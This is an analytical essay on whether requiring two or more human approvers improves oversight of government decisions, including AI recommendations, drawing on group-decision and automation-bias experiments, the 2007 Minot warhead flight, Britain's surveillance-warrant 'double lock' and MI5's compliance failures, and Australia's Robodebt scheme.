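This matters mainly because groups tend to make better decisions than individuals. *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (Blinder and Morgan, 2005) reports two experiments in which groups did better on average. Blinder had been vice chairman of the Federal Reserve.

In the first experiment, students drew balls from a computerised urn that began with equal numbers of red and blue. At an unknown point the mix changed to 70% of one colour, and they had to guess which. They scored points for a correct guess and lost one point for each draw they made after the change. Students played alone and then in groups of five. In the second experiment, students set interest rates for a simulated economy. Groups did better than individuals in both experiments, by almost the same margin.

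It made practically no difference whether three of the five students had to agree or all five. The groups did not simply follow their average or best player, so working together seems to have helped. They were also no slower than individuals, but Blinder and Morgan measured speed by how much information people needed before deciding, rather than how long they took. The result therefore isn't evidence against Hamilton's complaint that councils cause delay.

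In a later experiment, *Leadership in Groups*, Blinder and Morgan found that groups with a designated leader did no better than those without one, and that groups of eight did only slightly better than groups of four. A dominant Chair may therefore add less than is implied by the Federal Reserve's custom of deferring to the Chair. Gerlach describes a similar study by Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot, in which committees also beat individuals, and did better when members could discuss the decision than when they only voted.

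Discussion helped Blinder and Morgan's groups of students, but in the bribery experiments it helped pairs of officials agree on a corrupt deal. The outcomes probably differed because the participants had different incentives. The students all earned money for the right answer, so an objection from one was useful to the rest. Their results support the idea that joint approval protects against honest mistakes, but they are little evidence of how it would work with officials who would profit from the wrong decision.

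### From interest rates to coercive acts

Recording what each approver said makes it easier to establish who was responsible for a harmful action, but may discourage the objections that would have prevented it. How much this matters depends on the approval rule. The rate committee decides by majority, so a member who keeps quiet deprives the others of an argument but would probably have lost the vote anyway. Where approval must be unanimous, an official's unspoken objection may have been the only thing that could have stopped the action.

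Being named could also make officials more willing to refuse. A rate committee member who dissents alone risks looking foolish, but an official who signs an order to spy on a minister's rival risks disgrace. Officials have a reason to refuse if they expect readers of the record to punish improper surveillance, but a reason to sign if they expect more blame for an attack that surveillance might have prevented.

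Publishing only part of the discussion is a possible compromise. The Bank of England's rate committee debated freely on the first day of its meetings and read out prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day only, after eight years. Hansen and colleagues cite this as a way to encourage preparation without stifling debate. But outsiders still can't find out who changed whose mind on the first day.

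A published record also doesn't rule out open dissent. Metals Mine's *Why Fed Officials Rarely Vote Against the Chair* reports an unusual number of dissenting votes at recent Federal Reserve meetings, even though a new study found that members who dissent have less influence on later decisions.

The rate committee resembles a panel that approves surveillance or force in that its members are specialists who meet in private, and one senior person usually prevails. But it makes about eight decisions a year, with weeks to prepare for each, and none is about whether to watch or attack a particular person. The research on the committee concerns poor judgement rather than abuse, and none of it involves AI.

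The Federal Reserve's rate committee and the officials who approve government AI actions also answer to different audiences. The public learns the interest rate at once and can later see what happened to prices and jobs, but it may never hear of a secret surveillance order. The people who judge the approvers may then be their superiors, who may have wanted the order. Federal Reserve governors have terms of up to 14 years and still stopped disagreeing on the record. A junior official whose next promotion depends on the person making the request would probably find it harder to object.

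## Two people checking one automated system

Unlike the officials in the bribery experiments, who knew what harm they were doing, an official who approves an AI system's recommendation may fail to notice that it is wrong. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine fails to flag. In some experiments, pairs have caught no more of a machine's mistakes than one person working alone, even though two people have two chances to notice a mistake.

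### Crews in a simulated cockpit

Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, compared people working alone with people working in pairs in a flight simulator. Simple software, not AI in today's sense, monitored the instruments. Nearly all earlier research on automation bias had studied people working alone. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, gives the details. Of 144 students, 48 flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. They followed a moving target with a joystick and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed a marker on the map or a gauge went into its red zone. An automated aid announced these events and told them what to do.

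The students knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the map and gauges were always correct. Over four flights, the aid failed to report six events and gave six wrong instructions, such as reporting a gauge in the red zone when it was not. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot shared the job of watching the instruments but also had to solve multiplication problems.

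On average, students missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than individuals on either measure. If both members of a pair had checked independently, and as carefully as someone working alone, the pair would have missed about 0.6 events and followed about 1.8 wrong instructions.

Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions, rather than that they could, made no significant difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Students whose training explained automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions, 2.59 on average, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training and 3.31 for those told that they must verify. But no kind of training reduced the number of events that students missed.

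The co-pilots' multiplication problems may have hidden some of the benefit of a second person, and 48 pairs are too few to rule out a small benefit. Removing the aid would not clearly have helped either. In another of Skitka's experiments, 80 students worked alone, some with the aid and some without. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for those without it. Across all 100 events, however, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89, and the others to about 84.

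### Sagan's three reasons

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* lists Sagan's three reasons as common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation. All three could also affect officials who approve AI recommendations.

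A common-mode error is a single fault that makes every safeguard fail at once. Two approvers who read the same misleading file are likely to make the same mistake, however carefully they read it.

Social shirking means that each person does less because others are also responsible. Psychologists have measured a similar effect, called social loafing, in people who check machines. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes studies of a simulated chemical plant in which people checked fewer automated decisions when they had a partner. In one study, two partners together checked no more decisions than one person did alone.

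Overcompensation happens when people take more risks because they feel protected. A police unit might send weaker cases for approval if it trusts two reviewers to stop the bad ones. Experiments that test only the reviewers would miss this, because the researchers decide how many bad cases to include.

Ghaffarzadegan's simulation of Sagan's three mechanisms supported two of them, including common-mode error. Bunn replied in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that Sagan had shown only that the number of guards needs careful thought, not that adding guards would bring no substantial benefit. That seems right for approvers too, since whether a second one helps depends on how much less carefully each one checks and how often both make the same mistakes.

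### The warheads from Minot

On 30 August 2007, a B-52 bomber carried six nuclear warheads from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, and nobody on board knew. The Air Force was moving cruise missiles to Barksdale after removing their warheads. According to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), the bomber carried two racks of six missiles, one under each wing. Staff at Minot had changed the movement plan to send a different rack but had not updated the documents that crews used every day, so the crews collected the original rack, with its warheads still inside.

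Four groups should have checked what the missiles contained: the crew that opened the storage facility, the crew that towed the missiles, the aircraft's crew chief and the flight crew. If each group had independently caught 90% of such mistakes, only one in 10,000 would have got past all four. None of the groups followed the procedure properly. Raaberg's *Commander Directed Report of Investigation Concerning an Unauthorized Transfer of Nuclear Warheads* found that the navigator, who should have checked every missile, looked at only one, on the rack with no nuclear warheads.

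The incident fits two of Sagan's reasons well. The mistake had a common cause, because staff planned their work from the same inaccurate slides and ignored the signed weekly schedule. They also relied on each other. Raaberg, the general who investigated for the Air Force, wrote that staff "trusted each other, but never verified the information they received". Experience may have made this worse. The Los Angeles Times' *How warheads made an unplanned flight* reports that Minot's crews had already sent more than 200 missiles and knew the routine by heart.

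The evidence for overcompensation is weaker. The first check should have taken about 45 minutes and finished before any other work began, but crews had got into the habit of hitching up the trailer during the check. They may have felt safe doing so because later crews would check again, but the Defense Science Board's explanation is only that they wanted to work faster.

The towing crew at Barksdale did follow the procedure, and found the warheads. A single proper check before takeoff would therefore have been enough to prevent the flight, but several layers of checking had failed to do so.

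Investigators had more success establishing who was responsible. Raaberg interviewed more than 70 witnesses and identified people whose conduct might justify discipline. The Air Force relieved three commanders, two of whom had been in their posts only since June, according to DVIDS's *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident*. But the handover records were poor. The Air Force had dropped its requirement that crews record serial numbers and sign a form whenever bomber weapons changed hands. The Defense Science Board also found "significant confusion" about who had authority over moving nuclear weapons. Outsiders learned who was at fault mainly because an investigator could question everyone involved, which may not happen after a less alarming mistake.

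The inaccurate slides at Minot gave every checker the same false belief before the checking began. No AI was involved, but a wrong AI output might have much the same effect.

### When two reviewers catch less than one

Suppose one reviewer catches 60% of an AI system's bad recommendations. If a second reviewer is just as good, works independently and can also stop an action, the two together catch 84%, because both miss only 16% (0.4 × 0.4).

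If each reviewer slackens because the other is there and catches only 35% of bad recommendations, about 42% (0.65 × 0.65) get past both. The pair then catches about 58%, slightly less than the 60% caught by one careful reviewer. The pair matches the careful reviewer when each catches about 37%, the value of c for which 1 − (1 − c)² = 0.6. So two independent reviewers still do better than one unless each catches almost two-fifths fewer bad recommendations than before. Cymek notes that social loafing tends to be moderate, which suggests that slackening alone will often leave some of the benefit.

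The benefit shrinks faster if the reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose both read the same machine-written summary, and in 30% of bad cases the summary leaves out the fact that would reveal the problem. Out of 100 bad recommendations, the reviewers can then catch at most 70. A reviewer who catches 60% overall catches 60 of those 70, and an equally good second reviewer would catch about nine of the remaining ten. Together they catch 69%, compared with 84% if their mistakes were independent. Adding more reviewers who read the same summary could not raise the total above 70%.

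| Bad cases in which the summary hides the flaw | Pair's catch rate if each catches 60% | Pair's catch rate if each slackens to 35% | Rate each needs for the pair to match one reviewer at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 58% | 37% |
| 30% | 69% | 53% | 44% |
| 40% | 60% | 50% | 60% |

In the last row, one reviewer working alone already catches every visible flaw, so a second adds nothing. If working as a pair makes the reviewers at all less careful, they catch fewer of those flaws than one person would.

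### Groups that review AI advice

People who work alone often catch fewer than 60% of an AI system's mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received advice from a system that was right 75% of the time. With one interface, they overrode 43.8% of its wrong advice, but also 32.2% of its correct advice. With a richer interface, they overrode 35.4% of the wrong advice and 22.6% of the correct. The richer interface made people follow the AI more often but did not make them better at telling good advice from bad.

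These figures suggest that two independent reviewers like those with the first interface, each with a veto, would stop 68% of bad recommendations but also 54% of good ones. An agency that counted only the bad recommendations stopped would judge the arrangement very successful because it would overlook the good ones that were lost.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested how people judge tutoring with an AI's advice. When the AI was wrong, tutors who saw only its answer were wrong 66% of the time and online workers 75.5%, so expertise gave only some protection. Other tasks have produced better results. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked the requirements for default judgments, which courts can issue against people who do not respond to a lawsuit. They caught most of the AI's mistakes, and its correct advice improved their accuracy more than its wrong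 advice reduced it.

Experiments that compare groups with individuals are rarer, and two of them reached different results. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, asked 326 people to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Everyone saw predictions from COMPAS, an algorithm that several US states have used. It was right in only about 57% of the cases in the pool. Ninety-three people decided alone. The rest formed 92 groups that discussed each case in a chatroom and had to agree on an answer.

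The groups followed the algorithm more often than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and were no more accurate overall. Their chats showed that some groups used its prediction to settle disagreements. Groups whose members had more varied ways of judging defendants relied on the algorithm less, but they were no more accurate either. Joint approval carries a similar risk, because a unanimity rule can push people who disagree towards the answer the AI has already given. The groups were also willing to give the AI more of the credit when they and the AI were both right.

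Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026), in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, found that groups did better. Forty-six master's students solved 19 logic puzzles with advice from a simulated AI that was right on 13 of them. Twenty-two worked alone and the rest in groups of four. Everyone first answered without help. Some groups then saw the AI's advice before discussing the puzzle, and others saw it afterwards.

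| | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| The AI's own answers | 68% |
| Individuals with AI advice | 69% |
| Groups that discussed the puzzle before seeing the advice | 75% |
| Groups that saw the advice before discussing the puzzle | 79% |

People in groups were also less likely to switch from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one. But the sample was tiny (the paper reports six groups, though its statistics imply seven), and neither kind of group was significantly more accurate than the AI.

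The tasks may explain much of the difference between the two experiments. Someone who solves a logic puzzle can often show the others why the answer is right, but nobody can prove during a discussion that a defendant will reoffend. An official who spots a false match in a surveillance file can likewise show it to a colleague, while one who merely doubts a risk score is more like the groups in Chiang and colleagues' experiment.

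It is hard to say how far either result applies to government. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most writing on AI oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial tasks. Salimzadeh and Gadiraju write in *When in Doubt!* that researchers have a limited understanding of how groups of people work with AI systems.

### Separate checks and personal accountability

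Two reviewers can check independently if the second does not see the first one's conclusions. Cymek tested this in two experiments that simulated reading mammograms, each with about 20 people working alone and 40 working in pairs. In the first experiment, the second inspector in each pair could not see what the first had marked. The pairs showed no sign of loafing, and they found more targets than people working alone, though they also raised more false alarms. In the second experiment, the second inspectors could see the marks, and they spent significantly less time searching than the first inspectors. The pairs still found more targets than people working alone, so a second check can be useful even when it is not blind.

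A colleague's reputation can also affect how carefully people check. Cymek describes an earlier study in which people checked a document after someone else had reviewed it. They spent less time and missed more errors when the first reviewer was highly reliable, but not when that reviewer was less reliable. An AI system that is usually right might have the same effect on the people who check it.

Using a second AI system as a check raises a similar problem. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people made 50 predictions with advice from several AI systems. Agreement among the systems encouraged people to rely on them too much, while a single system that disagreed reduced the pressure to conform. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) favours combining human and AI judgements that were made independently, instead of showing people the AI's advice before they decide.

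Access to the original evidence may help more than an order to verify. Skitka asked 70 students to imagine that an aircraft's computer reported one engine on fire while the gauges showed the other failing. When told how reliable each source was, the students usually followed the more reliable one and showed no overall preference for the computer. This suggests that the students in the simulator made mistakes because they didn't look at the gauges, rather than because they distrusted them. In the earlier arithmetic, giving one of the two reviewers the original records instead of the summary would restore the pair's catch rate to 84%, if that reviewer caught 60% of bad cases both when the summary hid the flaw and when it didn't.

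Giving reviewers separate tasks should also reduce loafing, which is worse when people duplicate each other's work. One official could check whether the system had identified the right person, and the other whether the evidence justified surveillance. But then only one person looks for each kind of mistake. If each catches 60% of the mistakes in their own area, the pair catches 60% overall. Each would have to catch 84% to match two independent reviewers who both check everything and each catch 60%. Separate tasks are therefore a good idea only if they make each person much more careful or let each use expertise that the other lacks.

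Making people feel personally accountable is harder than telling them they are. Mosier, Skitka, Heers and a colleague studied airline pilots in simulated flights with automated equipment. The accountability the researchers imposed had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. Careful pilots may be more inclined to feel accountable, so this doesn't prove that an agency can produce the same care by assigning responsibility. Similarly, the students in Skitka's study who thought the aid had relieved them of responsibility made more errors.

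After the Minot flight, the Defense Science Board recommended that crews resume verifying serial numbers and signing a form at every handover. The form gives each signer something specific to check and records who claimed to have checked it.

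## Britain's two-step approval of surveillance warrants

Since 2018, Britain has applied joint approval to thousands of surveillance requests a year. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, when a minister decides to let an agency read a suspect's messages or break into a phone, a judge must normally approve that decision before the agency can act. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), to which these judges belong, defines this "double lock" in its *Useful Definitions*. The minister and the judge read the same application, so they can both miss whatever it leaves out.

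### From application to warrant

When MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, applies to intercept a suspect's calls, the government's *Interception of communications code of practice* requires officers to name or describe the target, explain why they need the interception, consider whether less intrusive means would do, and estimate the intrusion on other people's privacy. They must also give an assurance that MI5 will keep the material no longer than necessary. Because the target doesn't know about the application and can't oppose it, the code requires officers to make all reasonable efforts to take account of information that weakens their own case.

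A Secretary of State (usually the Home Secretary for MI5) then decides whether to issue the warrant. The interception must be necessary for national security, for preventing or detecting serious crime, or for economic interests that bear on national security. It must also be proportionate, and the minister must judge that there are satisfactory safeguards for how the material is copied, shared and deleted. If the target is a member of Parliament, the Prime Minister must also agree. For some police powers, a senior officer makes the decision instead of a minister.

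Next, a Judicial Commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, reviews the minister's decision. The Commissioner can ask for more information through the minister's department, which decides whether the minister also needs to see the answer.

The Commissioner applies the principles of judicial review. In an ordinary judicial review, a court asks whether a decision was lawful and rational, which is an easier test to pass than whether the judge would have made the same decision. But the Act also requires Commissioners to review decisions carefully enough to meet its general duties on privacy. In 2018 the first Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Sir Adrian Fulford, issued guidance on the review. Computer Weekly reported that it went further in letting Commissioners challenge ministers than many commentators had expected. IPCO (2018) described the guidance as not binding, so the strictness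 of the review may depend partly on who conducts it.

For interception warrants, the Act lists the minister's conclusions on necessity and proportionality for the Commissioner to review. It doesn't list the minister's conclusion about safeguards, which is where MI5's failure would occur.

A Commissioner who refuses a warrant must give written reasons. The minister can then drop the warrant or ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the Judicial Commissioners, to decide. If the head also refuses, the minister cannot appeal further. Under Naumov and Tao's strict definition, an ordinary Commissioner who approved a bad warrant would not be responsible for it, because the head could have overridden a refusal. Thompson would treat this as the familiar excuse that somebody else would have signed.

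In urgent cases, the minister can issue a warrant before a Commissioner has seen it. The code gives as examples a kidnapping and a drugs shipment about to arrive. A Commissioner must review the decision within three working days, and the warrant expires after five unless the minister renews it. If the Commissioner refuses, the warrant ends, the minister cannot appeal, and the agency must stop the surveillance as soon as it reasonably can. The Commissioner may also order the agency to destroy what it collected. But the refusal doesn't make the earlier surveillance unlawful, and the agency may already have listened to people's calls.

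### Thirteen refusals

The latest figures, for 2024, come from IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). Public authorities obtained 363,656 authorisations that year. About 95% were for communications data, such as records of who called whom, and Judicial Commissioners decided almost none of those. The table covers the main kinds of request that Commissioners did decide.

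| Type of request, 2024 | Considered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepting the communications of particular people or groups | 3,059 | 1 |
| Interfering with their phones, computers or other equipment | 3,036 | 8 |
| Intrusive surveillance, such as bugging a home | 515 | 0 |
| Bulk warrants and bulk personal datasets | 239 | 1 |
| Keeping legally privileged material, such as a lawyer's advice | 144 | 3 |
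| Examining material already collected, or identifying journalists' sources | 222 | 0 |
| Total | 7,215 | 13 |

Commissioners refused about one request in 555. They asked for clarification in 93 cases and approved most of those after the applicant supplied more information or revised the request. Urgent cases made up 264 of the 3,058 interception warrants and almost a fifth of the equipment warrants (565 of 3,028).

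The number of refusals doesn't measure how well the Commissioners catch improper requests, because nobody knows how many improper requests they received. If agencies sent 15 improper requests in 2024 and all 13 refusals were correct, the Commissioners caught 87% of them. If agencies sent 700, the Commissioners caught less than 2%.

Officers who expect a judge to read an application may drop a weak one or add the missing evidence first, and the refusal figures don't count these cases. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) also influences some applications before any formal decision. When the intelligence agencies asked it to look at draft applications for a new type of authorisation in 2024, it objected to how they had defined the categories of data.

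The workload is one reason for doubt. In October 2024 IPCO cut the number of Judicial Commissioners from 15 to 13 and each one's annual commitment from 90 days to 80. That leaves a combined 1,040 days a year, so at 2024's volume each Commissioner would make about seven decisions per working day, in addition to other duties. At that rate, Commissioners probably have time to read most applications properly but little time to investigate whether they are true.

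Undercover policing shows how little can be learned from a refusal rate. Before an undercover deployment can continue beyond 12 months, IPCO inspects the operation and writes a report, and a Commissioner must approve the renewal. From 2020 to 2024, Commissioners approved 482 renewals and refused none. They had more independent information than they usually get from an application, yet their refusal rate was even lower.

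Testing the decisions would give better evidence. IPCO could give a sample of approved applications to a second Commissioner who didn't know the outcome, or mix in deliberately flawed ones. It could also publish, as far as secrecy allows, what changed in the 93 cases that needed clarification. But these methods would test only how well judges assess what agencies send them. To find out whether the applications were honest and complete, inspectors would have to compare approved ones with the agencies' own files and count how many left out something important.

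Canada makes more of its reasoning public than Britain does. Its intelligence commissioner reviews whether ministers' decisions to authorise certain intelligence activities are reasonable. The Canadian Press (2026) reported that he received 14 such decisions in 2025 and approved 13 in full and one in part. That is also a high approval rate, but he says his decisions create a public record of his concerns and of how the agencies respond. Britain could not easily publish all 7,000 of its decisions, but it might be able to publish its 13 refusals.

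### What MI5 knew and what it told others

By law, MI5 must delete intercepted material once it no longer has grounds to keep it. For years it failed to do this properly in a computer system known in official documents only as the "technology environment". The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about the intelligence agencies, traced the failure through MI5's internal papers in *Liberty and Privacy International v Security Service* (2023). It dated the serious failings to late 2014. By January 2016 staff were warning about data in "ungoverned spaces", and an undated paper likened much of the system to the "wild west".

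MI5 did not tell the Investigatory Powers Commissioner about the problem until February 2019. The Home Office, which oversees MI5 for the Home Secretary, heard about it earlier, but in much milder terms than MI5 used internally.

| | Inside MI5 | What MI5 told the approvers |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | A paper warns that MI5 can't assure outsiders that it handles information lawfully | The Home Secretary hears of a "very high" risk of non-compliance, which MI5 is addressing |
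| April to July 2018 | A review finds that MI5 can't report confidently on whether it is meeting its legal obligations | Letters to the Home Office confirm that MI5 will be ready to comply fully with the new Act |
| October 2018 | Board members learn that systems are not handling data as the law requires | The Home Office hears that the risk has fallen from red to amber, so the Commissioner needs no briefing |
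| October to November 2018 | A board paper warns that the Commissioner might refuse further warrants | The Home Office hears that MI5 is managing the risks and needn't brief the Home Secretary |
| January 2019 | A committee of the board decides to tell the Commissioner | A week later, a letter to the Commissioner reports that introducing the Act "has gone well so far" |

The tribunal found no evidence that MI5 officers had tried to hide anything, but called the board's failure to tell the Commissioner "a serious misjudgement". The Commissioner's veto could have discouraged the board from reporting the problem, for fear of losing warrants, or encouraged it to come forward. In December 2018, MI5's information policy director urged the board to report the problem as soon as possible, partly because the consequences would be worse if the Commissioner discovered it himself.

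The Home Office had enough information to ask questions. In December 2013, an official told the Home Secretary that MI5 was keeping some material too long. The "red" risk first appeared in a quarterly report in December 2016. Officials arranged a separate meeting about it in February 2017, but nobody took minutes, and the senior official who oversaw MI5 could not attend. They planned to give ministers specific advice afterwards, but dropped the plan when a terrorist attacked Westminster Bridge on 22 March.

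That senior official told the tribunal he had understood the risk to mean that MI5 might fail in future, not that it was already breaking the law. The tribunal found this hard to follow because MI5 had described the risk as long-standing and very high. It quoted a Canadian judge who had criticised Canada's intelligence service for similar language. Officials can decide to accept a risk after weighing it against an operation's benefits, but they have no power to accept a breach of the law.

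### When the second approver found out

Ministers approved interception warrants without a judge until 31 May 2018, when the double lock began to apply to them. IPCO's *Safeguards governing investigatory powers now in effect* (2018) announced that December that the double lock covered all warrants for investigatory powers. Judicial Commissioners approved warrants for months without learning of a serious defect that MI5 had already documented. Because the double lock covered only the last part of the failure, the case can't show whether a judge catches more than a minister alone.

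Inspections had not revealed the defect either. An earlier watchdog, the Interception of Communications Commissioner, inspected MI5 on 26 November 2014 and concluded that its compliance was good. Eight days earlier, an MI5 minute had recorded that the agency was keeping "a vast amount of data" it didn't need.

The Commissioner acted quickly once MI5 disclosed the problem, sending inspectors in March 2019. On 5 April Fulford ruled that MI5 had undoubtedly held data unlawfully, and that ministers and judges had approved warrants on "an incomplete understanding of the true factual position". He warned that Commissioners would probably reject future applications unless MI5 could show it would handle new material lawfully. By October, inspectors had found MI5's arrangements adequate, though it had only begun to delete the old data.

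The Home Secretary had been more accommodating. On 27 March, after officials described significant shortcomings, he agreed to consider continuing to approve MI5's warrants while he waited for legal advice, because the warrants were important to national security. Only the Commissioner made future approvals depend on MI5 fixing the shortcomings. A second approver with a veto can therefore add a great deal of pressure, if someone tells him what is wrong.

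The tribunal thought that if the approvers had been better informed, they might have refused some of the warrants, and MI5 would probably have corrected its applications long before 2019.

### A corporate failure

The human rights groups Liberty and Privacy International brought the case, and the tribunal gave judgment in January 2023. It found that MI5 must tell ministers about serious, long-standing breaches when it asks for a warrant. It rejected the government's argument that the Home Secretary could rely on MI5's expertise and assume that the information was correct. The tribunal found that, after repeated warnings, it was irrational not to ask how bad the problem was, and that ministers had issued unlawful warrants from late 2014 until 5 April 2019.

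The tribunal blamed no individual. It described "a widespread corporate failure" and thought it would be unfair to single out the people identified in the proceedings. It penalised nobody, and it declined to cancel the warrants, order MI5 to destroy the data or award compensation. Its reasons were that MI5 had kept only a small proportion of the material too long, that there was no evidence of harm to any individual, and that cancelling warrants or destroying data would damage national security. It treated the public judgment as part of the remedy and sent its findings to the Prime Minister, as the law required.

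This is close to the collective responsibility that Thompson rejected. Yet the judgment contains much of what his alternative needs. The statement that MI5 kept data unlawfully may cover the work of hundreds of people over several years. But only a few people decided to tell the Home Office in October 2018 that the Commissioner needed no briefing, and they did so after the board had heard that the systems were breaking the law. The tribunal's caution was reasonable, because those people were not on trial, but the judgment describes no later process that would assess them individually.

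The Home Secretary's share of the blame is harder to judge. Privacy International's *Press* (2023) accused successive Home Secretaries of ignoring signs that MI5 was acting unlawfully. The tribunal ruled that the office had breached its duty to inquire, but found no sign that officials had ever advised a Home Secretary on how serious the problem was. Three people held the post during those years, and the tribunal didn't divide responsibility among them. Under Thompson's test, poor advice is a partial excuse. But the reports of December 2016 and March 2017 reached the Home Secretary, and both described a red risk that MI5 was breaking the law. The Home Secretary should have asked about that risk.

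The two groups also argued that the whole oversight system had failed because it relied on MI5 to report itself. The tribunal rejected this, citing the Commissioner's vigorous response in 2019. That response is good evidence that the Commissioner can correct a fault he knows about, but much weaker evidence that he can find one an agency hasn't mentioned. The groups had the better argument on that narrower point.

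Outsiders could reconstruct so much because MI5 had kept minutes and board papers and the two groups went to court to get an account of them. Some of the tribunal's reasons are in a closed judgment that the public can't read.

Later events gave further reason to worry about candour. In 2023 the Foreign Secretary denied the Commissioner access to certain documents, the first such refusal by any public authority, and the Commissioner obtained them only in September 2024. Then IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) reported that MI5 had misled both the courts and IPCO in a case about one of its informants. In a conversation with a BBC journalist, an MI5 officer had departed from the agency's policy of neither confirming nor denying who its informants are, but MI5 twice assured IPCO that nobody had done so. The case was not about warrants,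 but the present Commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, said more generally, "Failings of candour undermine the entire basis of oversight and accountability."

### Bulk datasets after 2024

Intelligence agencies also hold bulk personal datasets, which are large collections of information about people, most of whom are of no interest to them. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, a double lock ordinarily applies here too. A Commissioner reviews the Secretary of State's decision to issue a warrant for a dataset or a class of datasets.

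The *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* loosened the two-step approval for datasets in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy. The head of the agency, or someone acting for the head, now authorises the agency to keep and examine such a dataset. The minister approves only the general arrangements for storing and protecting such data. A Judicial Commissioner must still approve the agency's decision, unless the dataset falls within a category that a Commissioner has already approved, in which case the agency can normally proceed without seeking outside approval.

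Approving a category in advance saves time on harmless material, such as published reference works, but it also makes blame easier to dispute. If a dataset later turns out to be sensitive, the agency can say that the Commissioner approved the category, and the Commissioner can truthfully say that he never saw the dataset.

A second new procedure covers datasets that an agency examines while another organisation holds them. The full double lock applies, but IPCO expects both approvers to face a lot of uncertainty. The agency often can't know in advance exactly what the other organisation holds. Auditing the agency's searches afterwards may also be technically impossible or risk revealing who it is interested in.

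Unlike the MI5 judgment, which concerned the storage and deletion of data, the 2024 changes involve AI. A draft code of practice suggested that an agency could consider how it meant to use a dataset when judging people's expectation of privacy, and gave building and testing machine-learning models as an example. IPCO agreed that the intended use was relevant, but warned that training a model would not necessarily lower that expectation and might raise it, depending on the model's purpose. An agency that wants to put training data in the less private category will therefore have to persuade a Commissioner that the category has proper limits. IPCO's inspectors also now use a framework to identify which uses of AI fall within their oversight.

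## Australia's Robodebt scheme

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian scheme to collect debts from welfare recipients, which ran from 2015 to 2019. One of the two government departments working on the plan objected in writing that it might be unlawful, but the plan still passed through ministers and a cabinet committee. The scheme used simple automation, without machine learning. A program divided a person's income by a number of fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had declared.

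Most of what outsiders know about these approvals comes from a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel people to give evidence. Catherine Holmes, a retired chief justice of Queensland, led it and reported in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview.

### How averaging creates a false debt

Australian law ties most of these benefits to what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office had only the totals that employers reported, often for a whole year. Under Robodebt, the Department of Human Services compared those totals with what people had declared and told people to explain any difference online. If someone didn't reply, or just confirmed the employer's total, the program spread the income evenly over the period and treated the average as the person's fortnightly earnings.

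Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, which the program spreads evenly over all 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. Suppose also, using made-up rates, that the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. The program calculates that she should have received only A$50 a fortnight. It bills her for 13 × A$450, or A$5,850, plus a 10% penalty of A$585, even though she declared everything correctly and owes nothing.

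Before Robodebt, Human Services rarely used averaging, and usually did so when the recipient agreed that the average matched their real earnings. Its officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve an overpayment. They contacted each recipient and could ask the employer for details. Robodebt removed most of this work, and by late 2016 the department was sending 20,000 letters a week.

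### How the legal warning disappeared

The idea came from the compliance branch of Human Services. In June 2014 its staff wrote that the law did not prevent it, citing a section that allowed averaging only in particular circumstances. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the two officials behind the idea were not lawyers, and the commission found no evidence that they knew then that their method was unlawful.

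Another department, Social Services, had the expertise and was responsible for welfare law and policy. Late in 2014 its lawyers advised that an averaged debt "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Human Services also had evidence that the method was inaccurate. In its own analysis that year, just over 95% of the debts calculated by averaging differed from those that staff calculated by hand.

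In January 2015 Social Services sent its objections to Human Services, where a general manager named Mark Withnell passed them to two colleagues with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD". The compliance officials' reply did not answer the legal point. Withnell then redrafted the brief for ministers without mentioning averaging or a need to change the law.

Social Services repeated its advice, and the final brief, dated 12 February, included a warning that the law would have to change, but a reader could easily have missed that averaging was the reason. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, signed the brief on 20 February. He agreed that the two departments should work together on the plan and the necessary changes to policy and law.

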